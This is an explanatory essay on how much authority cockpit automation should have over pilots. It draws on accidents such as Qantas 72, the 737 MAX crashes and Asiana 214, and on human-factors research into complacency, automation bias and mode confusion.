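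The A320 does badly on pilot command and well on monitoring the pilot, since its computers check every request the pilot makes. Its result on information is mixed. The two sidesticks are not linked, so neither pilot can feel or easily see what the other is doing, and the thrust levers stay still while the autothrust changes the power. Billings reported that neither feature was known to have caused trouble so far, but he wanted airlines to keep watching. He also asked whether pilots who believed they were protected would become less careful about the limits. The aircraft is very predictable in normal law, but after a failure the same pull on the stick can have a different result.

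The 777 does better on command and information. Its control columns are linked and move when the autopilot moves the controls, and its thrust levers move with the autothrottle. It also monitors the pilot, but the pilot can override its resistance. If the principles carry equal weight, the 777 satisfies them better overall. That judgment depends heavily, however, on what counts as a compelling reason to limit the pilot, and Airbus could reply that preventing stalls is one.

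To show why pilots need authority, Billings cited the crew of an advanced wide-body airliner who had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. A level turn at 50 degrees needs about 1.6 g, which is well inside the A320's limits, and normal law would have allowed it unless the aircraft was already close to the stall, where the bank limit falls to 45 degrees. His stronger example is the pilots who exceeded the legal load limits during a recovery and brought back a damaged aircraft, though a protected aircraft might not have got into the upset.

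### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain glided it onto the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard got out, five of them with serious injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*.

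The pilots had no time to finish the checklist for losing both engines, but the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity. This kept the aircraft in normal law, with its stall protection working. The NTSB found that starting the unit improved the outcome.

The protection had a drawback in the last few seconds. The captain had trouble holding his intended speed, so the aircraft came in slowly and at a high angle of attack. When he pulled back to flare, the stall protection reduced the response. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the FAA's account of the accident, states that it "inhibited the flare". The angle of attack rose from about 8 degrees to about 13, and the aircraft touched down at about 125 knots. The maximum angle for that weight and flap setting was 17.5 degrees, according to a passage from the NTSB report that a pilot quotes in the forum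 thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, so some margin remained unused.

A pilot with full control of the elevators might have used some of that margin to hit the water more gently, but he might also have stalled a few feet above it. The NTSB considered the protection valuable because it let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. The NTSB also found that the high angle of attack had made the flare difficult and contributed to the high descent rate at touchdown. It recommended that Airbus operators teach pilots how the protection can affect the aircraft's pitch response, which Airbus' courses had left out. The accident did not lead to a redesign of the control law.

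### Qantas 72

Three months earlier, on 7 October 2008, the same kind of software had injured more than a hundred people on an aircraft that was flying safely. Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet. The A330 has three units that measure air data and motion. One began sending brief false values, or spikes, for every quantity it measured. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false.

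Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, the aircraft lost 650 feet, and almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). The captain reported that pulling back on the sidestick had no effect at first. A second, milder pitch-down followed within three minutes, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

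With three units, one faulty unit should not have been able to do this. The computers compared the three readings of angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value instead of the current readings for 1.2 seconds. This method handled a single spike very well, but if the same unit produced several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, the computers could treat a later one as valid data.

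The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. It classed the effect as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, and found its frequency within the limit set by the certification rules, about one hazardous failure in every ten million flight hours. Reviews, simulations and tests in 1991 and 1992 had not revealed the flaw. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the faulty unit and then redesigned the software so that false data from any single unit could not affect the calculation.

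Flight computers can reject the correct reading when two sensors fail together. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at the same angle as it climbed away from Bilbao. Because their readings matched, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stabilised it by holding the stick back. They eventually switched off one of the air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law, a control mode without that protection. Pilots of an aircraft with hard limits can therefore override them, but they have to know which computer to turn off.

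### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing traditionally gave the pilot final authority, and the 737 MAX was not a fly-by-wire aircraft in the sense that the A320 is. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. To make it feel like the earlier models, Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack became too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The stabiliser can overpower the elevators if it moves far enough.

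On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a misaligned replacement angle-of-attack sensor (Bellamy, 2019). MCAS used only that sensor. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain trimmed it back up with the switch on his control column. A few seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* attributes the repetition to a single software mistake that let a pilot's trim input reset MCAS, which should have reset only after the measured angle fell below the threshold. After 24 such cycles, the captain handed over to the first officer, who trimmed less against MCAS, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

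Indonesia's investigators found the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. Neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned MCAS, according to their statement in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the finding that, with MCAS activating repeatedly, Boeing's assumptions turned out to be incorrect. The investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance, its pilots' training and their reporting of faults.

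The pilots could override the system with a pair of switches that cut off power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew who flew the same aircraft the evening before had used them, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and had flown on to Jakarta. Defenders of the original design can cite that flight. But on the next one, the pilots faced several warnings at once, caused by a system they had never heard of, and did not use the switches.

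By the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. On 10 March 2019 an angle-of-attack sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people aboard.

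Regulators grounded the MAX for more than a year and a half. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, the new software compares both sensors, activates MCAS only once, and never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilot can't counteract it with the column alone. If the sensors disagree, MCAS switches off. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the agency also required an alert that shows pilots when the sensors disagree.

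The original MCAS failed most of Billings's tests. The Lion Air pilots could not monitor or predict a system they did not know existed, and it gave no indication of its purpose as it worked against them. The switches gave them command only in a formal sense. *Crew Awareness of and Authority Over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy*, a position paper from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, has since set a stricter standard. It says that pilots should be able to take full control when they wish, without needing "exceptional skill, alertness, or strength". The original MCAS clearly did not meet this standard and, on a literal reading, neither does any A320 in normal law.

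### Collision-avoidance commands

A system can also overrule people without moving the controls. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply, and calculates the time to the closest approach by dividing distance by closing speed. At high altitude, it issues a command to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory, about 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet. Two jets flying head-on at a combined 900 knots would still be nearly nine nautical miles apart at that point. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate to command one pilot to climb and the other to descend.

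Pilots did not fully trust the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) at first. Billings reported in 1991 that a few seemingly paradoxical advisories had led some people in aviation to propose disabling the advisories until the software was completely dependable. He also saw that crews might have no time to judge whether an advisory made sense, so he approved of the earlier traffic alert, which gives pilots a chance to look for the other aircraft before they have to act.

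On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, its TCAS commanded a climb, while the freighter's TCAS commanded a descent. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the freighter's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

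The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The controller did not know what instructions the crews had received from TCAS, and the German investigators found that the international rules on which instruction should prevail were incomplete and partly contradictory. ICAO then made explicit that a pilot must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that the controller must not interfere until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. A later version of the TCAS software is also better at reversing advisories when one of the aircraft does not comply.

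A collision-avoidance system's command takes precedence over a human controller's, while the captain keeps legal responsibility for the manoeuvre. Pilots still usually fly the manoeuvre by hand, but since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot that can fly it, much as Billings had expected. Pilots can disconnect the autopilot at any time.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) can take control of a fighter from its pilot. It continuously predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path is about to touch the ground and the pilot has done nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. This can save a pilot who is disoriented, distracted, or unconscious from the g-forces of a hard turn. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with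 a switch on the stick.

Simpson writes in an opinion article in Aerospace America that pilots at first resented losing control in this way but now widely accept Auto-GCAS, which she says has saved more than a dozen lives. She gives no survey of acceptance, but her claim is believable given the lives saved. Pilots probably also accept the system because it waits until almost the last possible moment, so they rarely feel it intervene when they are deliberately flying low. Airline pilots had distrusted early ground-proximity warnings because of false alarms, and Billings reported that some crews had ignored genuine warnings, with tragic results.

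An automatic recovery system on an airliner, which is limited to 2.5 g, would have to take over earlier than one on an aircraft that can pull 5 g, when the pilots might still be about to correct the problem themselves. The radius of a pull-up is roughly v² ÷ (g × (n − 1)), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load factor. At 200 metres per second, the radius is about 1,000 metres at 5 g and 2,700 metres at 2.5 g. Recovering from a 30-degree dive would therefore take about 140 metres of height at 5 g and 360 metres at 2.5 g.

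## Why pilots monitor reliable automation poorly

The protections on a fly-by-wire airliner act only near the edge of its flight envelope. An autopilot that descends slowly at a normal speed, or levels off at the wrong altitude, stays well inside those limits, so the first defence is for the pilot to notice the error.

Pilots monitoring reliable automation seldom find a fault. Suppose an autopilot drops out of altitude hold without a command once in 10,000 hours, and a pilot checks the altimeter every 30 seconds. The pilot will make about 1.2 million checks for each one that reveals the fault. Radio calls, paperwork and route changes also need immediate attention. So the pilot looks less often, or keeps up the routine without really looking. The other pilot can't tell from a callout of "checked" whether the pilot really looked.

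### Eastern 401

Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people aboard, was approaching Miami on the night of 29 December 1972 when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew abandoned the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the unlit Everglades. The captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. Both pilots then worked on the light fitting, which had jammed, while the flight engineer climbed into a compartment below the cockpit to look at the wheel.

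One of the pilots, probably the captain as he turned to speak to the flight engineer, lightly pushed the control column. This released the altitude hold but left the autopilot on, and the aircraft began a descent too gentle to feel. When it was 250 feet low, a chime sounded once at the flight engineer's station, but he was still below and neither pilot reacted. A controller who saw 900 feet on his radar asked how things were coming along, but did not mention the altitude. The first officer noticed the loss of altitude only seconds before the aircraft hit the ground, killing 101 people. The nose wheel was down, but its indicator bulbs had burnt out.

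Each pilot had an altimeter in front of him and could have seen the loss of altitude at a glance. The NTSB attributed the crash to the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. It also found that the captain had not made sure that one pilot kept track of the aircraft's progress. The crew had engaged the autopilot to free themselves for other work, so boredom does not explain the accident.

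### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation can make the human's job harder. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, and took some examples from aircraft. Her argument has six premises:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they cannot work out how to automate. The main tasks left over are watching the system and taking over when it fails.
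2. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. A formerly expert operator may overcorrect like a novice, and then struggle to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy handling.
3. It also requires knowledge that people retrieve less easily when they seldom use it, and an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over in order to build up that picture.
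4. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
5. Alarms can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed.
6. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. A person therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

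Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She also doubted the traditional remedy of making operators keep a log, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Pilots can likewise make a cockpit callout without noticing what they are saying.

The half-hour limit came from laboratory research already more than thirty years old. Researchers later tested other parts of the argument on pilots, including the premise about skill, and found that pilots retained handling and thinking skills to different degrees. The sixth premise is more an argument than a prediction, and it applies to some cockpit tasks better than others. A pilot cannot recalculate the most economical speed faster than the FMS, but can easily compare the altimeter with the altitude that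 the controller assigned, which nobody did on Eastern 401.

Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects. If fuel drains unevenly from the wings, for instance, an autopilot can hold the wings level by applying more and more aileron. A pilot who watches only the attitude and heading sees nothing wrong until the autopilot can no longer compensate.

### What pilots think about when the automation is working

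Advocates of cockpit automation expected it to free pilots to think ahead. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) tested this by asking pilots what they were thinking about. Eighteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 11,000 flying hours, each flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy Airport in a NASA simulator. The arrival had two crossing restrictions, points that the aircraft had to pass at a set altitude and, in one case, a set speed.

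Each pilot chose whether to let the FMS manage the whole descent or to decide when to descend and set the altitudes and speeds on the panel. In both cases the automation steered the aircraft from point to point. Every two minutes an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally (such as planning ahead), or something else, such as dinner. Each pilot answered eight times, giving 144 answers in total.

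| Situation at the prompt | Answers | Task at hand | Flight more generally | Unrelated to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot setting the descent on the panel | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| FMS managing the descent | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a crossing restriction | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting a crossing restriction | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| A pilot operating the panel or FMS | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
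| Neither pilot operating them | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

The advocates were partly right, because pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight when the FMS managed the descent. The share of thoughts unrelated to the flight was also slightly lower with more automation. Pilots' minds wandered when the flight was going well, at either level of automation, and when nobody was operating the equipment.

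The experiment was small, and the pilots chose which level of automation to use. Some avoid the FMS when they expect a controller to change the plan, so they may have used the two levels in different situations. The rate of unrelated thought while missing a restriction is based on two answers out of 28. The experiment also didn't compare either level with flying by hand. However, Casner and Schooler expected more mind wandering on real long-haul flights, because the pilots in the experiment knew that researchers were observing them and were flying a short, demanding arrival.

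The pilots seem to have saved their unrelated thoughts for moments when they believed that all was well. That is sensible if they are right, so a wandering mind is not always a lapse. But the belief can be wrong, as it was when Eastern 401's crew thought the autopilot was holding their altitude.

### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers use "complacency" to mean poor monitoring caused by assuming that a system is working. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues reported the first experimental evidence of it in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). They gave 24 adults three tasks on one computer screen. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand, while the computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. The researchers warned them that the computer would miss some malfunctions and that they would have to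 catch these themselves within ten seconds.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. One group of participants had a computer that performed the same way in every block, catching 14 malfunctions (87.5 percent) for half the group and nine (56.25 percent) for the other half. The second group had a computer that alternated between the two rates. Both groups had performed similarly well when they did the task by hand. From the second block onwards, the group with the constant system caught significantly fewer of the malfunctions that the computer missed. The group with the changing system caught more than 80 percent of them after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

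The constant group did no better with the poor system than with the good one. This suggests that unvarying performance, rather than high reliability, made people stop checking. But the groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Even the better system missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, a failure rate no airline would accept in an autopilot. The researchers argued that the effect could persist at reliabilities of 99 percent or more but did not test this.

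The effect also depended on people having other work to do. In the version published the following year, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, so this finding doesn't refute it. But it shows that people can neglect an automatic system because they are busy as well as bored.

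Automation bias is a related error, in which people rely on an automatic aid instead of looking at the evidence. *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, divides it into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid gave no alert. In a commission error, the person follows the aid although other information shows it is wrong.

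To find out whether the aid itself was responsible, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 student volunteers fly a basic simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the response rate of the aided group was far lower than that of the other group. The students were not pilots, but the control group helps rule out ordinary carelessness as the cause of the errors. *Automation*, a research report that compared people with and without an aid on the same events, likewise traced the omission errors to the presence of the aid. It also found that performance improved modestly on events where the aid did not err. An airline could therefore be better off overall with an imperfect aid, provided that the aid's errors are rare or the crew can catch them another way.

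### Monitoring failures in accidents

The most commonly cited accident statistic on the subject comes from the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), which found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge another crew member's error in 31 of 37 accidents (84 percent). The review identified 302 errors in all, and the type that most often went unchallenged was a captain's failure to act, such as not abandoning a bad approach.

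That percentage is high partly because of how the NTSB chose the accidents. US airlines had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The NTSB conducted major investigations of 75 and studied the 37 of those in which it had already named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The 31 accidents make up 41 percent of the major investigations and 11 percent of all the accidents. Both figures are minimums, because the study did not look for monitoring failures in the other accidents.

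Studying only accidents also leaves out the cases in which monitoring worked. Suppose that on each of 1,000 flights, the pilot flying makes an error that will cause a crash unless the other pilot catches it. If the other pilot catches 990 of these errors, ten aircraft crash, and all ten accidents involve a monitoring failure, even though monitoring succeeded 99 percent of the time. So the NTSB's figure shows that better monitoring might have prevented many of these accidents, but not how often pilots monitor badly. The same caution applies to an ICAO review that Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues cite in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*. ICAO judged that the crew had not monitored properly in half of 24 accidents involving controlled flight towards terrain.

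The NTSB figure is also weak evidence about automation. None of the 37 aircraft had a highly automated cockpit with video displays, and the study counted failures to catch a colleague's errors. It did not separate pilots who missed an error from those who noticed it and kept quiet. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that role, and the captain was flying in over 80 percent of the accidents. Some first officers may well have seen the problem and hesitated to correct the captain.

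### Designing and training better monitoring

Many specialists think airlines can improve monitoring by treating it as a task with its own procedures. If people monitor well when they have nothing else to do, crews can avoid other work when a deviation would be dangerous. In 35 of 107 incidents that pilots reported confidentially to NASA, the monitoring pilot was too preoccupied with other duties to catch an error in time. In 13 of those 35, the distraction was head-down work, most commonly paperwork or programming the FMS, some of which crews can do earlier or later.

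Active monitoring also requires the pilot to do something with the information. Before a level-off, for example, the pilot monitoring might state the altitude the controller assigned, read the altimeter aloud, and say when the aircraft should stop climbing. These steps are harder to do without looking at the instruments than saying "checked". The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, promoted better monitoring in a 2014 guide for airlines, and US rules now require airlines to train pilots in monitoring.

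The experimental support is encouraging but thin. Casner and Schooler cite an earlier experiment by Casner on visual flying, in which even perfunctory conversation between pilots about where they were and where they were going reversed the loss of awareness that came with advanced navigation equipment. In two other experiments, with students and professional pilots, training about automation bias reduced students' omission errors, but the bias persisted in two-person crews despite improved displays and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing. A second pilot is therefore not an independent safeguard if both trust the same aid.

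Another option is to make the computer fail deliberately so that people have more failures to find, but Bainbridge rejected this because operators would stop trusting the computer. Casner and Schooler suggested that the system could instead give pilots occasional tasks when all was going well. They warned that merely removing the remaining faults might lead to more mind wandering. Bainbridge preferred to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She proposed this to preserve their skill, but it would also give them a reason to look at the instruments.

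## How pilots lose track of what the automation is doing

Checking the instruments helps only if the pilot knows what they should show, which depends on the mode the automatic systems are in. A falling speed is normal in one mode because the autothrottle is about to correct it, but in another it means that neither the autothrottle nor the pilot is controlling the speed.

Mode confusion is a mismatch between what the automation is doing and what the pilot believes it is doing. It can occur even when every component is working. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, defines the resulting mistake, called a mode error, as carrying out an intention in a way that would suit one mode when the device is in another. The chapter classifies this as a joint failure of human and machine, because the user has lost track of the mode and the device responds differently to the same input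 in different modes.

### Three routes to mode confusion

The simplest way for pilots to lose track is to select the wrong mode. For example, a knob might set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A pilot who wants a 3.3-degree descent but has left the knob in rate mode may get 3,300 feet per minute, when a 3.3-degree descent at 140 knots needs only about 800 feet per minute.

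The system can also change mode by itself. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot can command a fixed rate of climb. If that rate is too high and the speed strays too far from its target, the autopilot switches to "level change", a mode that keeps the speed near its target and lets the rate of climb vary. This prevents a dangerous loss of speed, but the aircraft may suddenly climb at a very different rate even though nobody has touched the controls.

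Finally, a mode can behave differently depending on another setting. One 737 crew levelled off at 29,000 feet on a controller's instruction but left the planned 31,000 in the FMS. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 before the crew worked out why. Once they started down, the FMS commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its calculated path.

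### Sarter and Woods's studies

The 737 examples come from *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), which reports three studies of how airline pilots used the FMS and its modes. Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 of one airline's 737-300 pilots, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. This lack of understanding was much more common among pilots new to computerised cockpits (54 percent of 104) than among those who had flown one before (11 percent of 19).

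The response rate was 15 percent, and pilots with a complaint had more reason to reply, so these figures may overstate the problem. The pilots' descriptions of particular incidents are more useful. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Another 38 concerned the FMS's vertical guidance, often because pilots could not picture the path it had calculated.

Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews train for the 737-300. The crews learned the basic procedures quickly, but in the later sessions they struggled mostly with how the functions worked together. For instance, a pilot who could describe what the autothrottle did during a normal take-off might be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

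The third study tested this in a simulator. Twenty pilots each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the 737-300, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built the flight around problems that the first two studies had revealed, and asked questions along the way. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse on unusual events:

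- Asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle. Below 64 knots, it would push the thrust levers forward again after the pilot had pulled them back.
- Only five could name both of the main mode indications that appear during the take-off roll.
- Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode after it had captured the radio beams, which they might have to do to avoid another aircraft.
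- When the beam that guides the descent failed, some took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which its symbols had vanished.

These failure rates do not apply to ordinary flights, because the researchers chose events likely to expose gaps in knowledge. Some of the pilots also said afterwards that they would have held the thrust levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, since pilots who did not expect the levers to move would have had no reason to hold them.

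The study shows that competence in routine flying can hide gaps in pilots' understanding of the automation, even from the pilots themselves. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods used the term "automation surprise" for cases in which the automation does something its operator did not expect. They attributed these surprises to pilots' incomplete understanding of the modes and to displays that gave weak feedback. The two causes reinforce each other, because a pilot who can't see what the system did has little chance of learning from it.

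### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in good visibility. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777. The pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot sat behind them as an observer. The radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service. According to *Operational Factors*, a presentation by NTSB investigators, the pilot flying had never made a visual approach in a real aircraft without that beam, and felt stressed about it.

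Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces much of the NTSB's account of the approach. At 11:21 the aircraft was descending through 6,300 feet at 211 knots. The autopilot was in flight level change mode, which controls speed with the elevators, and the autothrottle was in hold mode, which leaves the thrust levers where they are. This combination is safe for a descent.

The aircraft was at 4,800 feet, 14 nautical miles from the runway, when the controller told the crew to slow to 180 knots. The pilot flying set the new speed, and the autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft. The rate of descent fell to about 300 feet per minute, so the aircraft drifted above the three-degree path to the runway. At 4,300 feet, the pilot flying switched the autopilot to vertical speed mode and soon set a descent of 1,000 feet per minute. The autothrottle then changed to speed mode, which adjusts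 thrust to hold the selected speed.

A descent of 1,000 feet per minute was too slow to bring the aircraft back down to the path. By the time the crew lowered the landing gear, at about 3,500 feet and 188 knots, they were about 900 feet too high. The instructor said this seemed a little high, and the pilot flying increased the descent to 1,500 feet per minute. But he returned to 1,000 feet per minute when the aircraft was at 2,600 feet and 178 knots, still several hundred feet above the path. Five miles out, it was 400 feet above the path at 174 knots. At about this point he set the control panel to 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing.

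Then he selected flight level change again. An NTSB investigator quoted by AeroSafety World said the pilot thought this would minimise thrust and let him descend and slow down faster, and had apparently forgotten the 3,000-foot setting. The pilot remembered considering pressing the button but not whether he had done so.

Flight level change takes the aircraft towards the altitude selected on the panel, which was now above it. The autothrottle went into thrust mode and began pushing the levers forward, and the autopilot raised the nose. The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. On the 777, overriding the autothrottle during flight level change puts it into hold mode. The autothrottle had also been in hold mode five minutes earlier, but the autopilot was controlling the speed then. Now only the pilot could control the speed, and he believed the autothrottle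 was doing it.

| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Autothrottle mode | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | 1,550 | 172 | Thrust | Pilot flying selects flight level change |
| 11:26:29 | 1,500 | 169 | Thrust | Pilot flying disconnects the autopilot |
| 11:26:33 | Between 1,500 and 1,300 | Between 169 and 165 | Hold | Levers reach idle |
| 11:26:55 | 1,000 | 151 | Hold | Aircraft still about 240 feet above the path |
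| 11:27:15 | 500 | 137 | Hold | Speed matches the approach target |
| 11:27:31 | 219 | 122 | Hold | Runway lights show the aircraft far too low |
| 11:27:39 | 124 | 114 | Hold | Low-speed alert sounds |
| 11:27:43 | About 90 | About 110 | Hold | Instructor says "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 11:27:47 | 39 | 103 | Thrust | Stall warning active |
| 11:27:50 | Seawall | 106 | Thrust | Impact |

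The autothrottle was in hold mode for 70 seconds before anyone added thrust. The pilot flying told investigators that it would always maintain the selected speed while it was switched on, and would resume control if a pilot moved the levers and let go. He also expected it to add power by itself at the minimum speed, as the Airbus A320 he had flown before would have. The 777 had a similar function, but it did not work in hold mode.

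The word "HOLD" appeared at the top of both pilots' main displays, boxed in green for the first ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. The NTSB commented that this was unsurprising, because research shows that pilots often miss mode changes, especially unexpected ones (Lacagnina, 2014, *Mismanaged Descent*). The instructor was also setting the flaps when the pilot flying selected flight level change without announcing it.

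An informal practice among Asiana's pilots could then have corrected the error by accident. When flying visually, they would switch off both flight directors and then switch the instructor's or monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off at once would have put the autothrottle into speed mode, and it would have held 137 knots. But the instructor switched off only the other pilot's flight director.

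At 500 feet the aircraft was near the correct path and exactly at the target speed, but it was still slowing and was descending too fast to stay on the path. The engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was losing 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing. When the lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was getting low, the pilot flying raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further because the engines were idling. He recalled thinking that he would fail the flight if all four lights turned red.

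### How the NTSB divided the cause

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists four crew failures as the probable cause: the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, the crew monitored the speed inadequately, and they were late to abandon the landing. The NTSB listed the complexity of the autopilot and autothrottle, and their inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, as contributing factors. The others were the crew's nonstandard communication, poor training in visual approaches, the instructor's inadequate supervision, and fatigue.

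Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to watch the speed but argued they had reasonably relied on the autothrottle. According to KQED, the airline said the autothrottle should have maintained speed after the pilot's override, and US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. Asiana had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but interviews with its pilots support part of its case. One instructor captain wrongly predicted the autothrottle would stay in speed mode after an override, and another did not know what it would do. Asiana's chief 777 pilot knew that hold mode gave no low-speed protection but said the training course did not cover this. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's crews since 2006 learned it only from a 2012 update to Boeing's manual.

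Even so, the airspeed was displayed throughout, and the pilots did not need to understand hold mode to read it. The NTSB was therefore right to put poor monitoring among the main causes. But the pilots' mistaken belief about the autothrottle also helps explain why they watched the speed so little, so the belief and the poor monitoring are hard to separate as causes.

Asiana's proposed redesign would also have a drawback, because a pilot who pulls the thrust levers to idle usually wants them to stay there. In the abandoned take-off that Sarter and Woods described, the danger was that the autothrottle would push the levers forward again, whereas at San Francisco the danger was that it would leave them at idle. A pilot needs to know which the autothrottle will do, and that varies with the aircraft, the mode and the phase of flight.

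### Fewer modes, clearer displays and spoken changes

One remedy is to reduce the number of modes, or of special cases within them. Sarter and Woods's *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?* argues that the flexibility of many modes requires the operator to know more and keep track of more. The 737 pilots Sarter and Woods studied relied on a small set of familiar methods anyway, so they might lose little in an aircraft with fewer modes. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) also calls for simpler design, as well as better training. Simplification would help even pilots who had forgotten their training, but changing a certified aircraft is slow, and removing a mode can take away something useful in an unusual situation.

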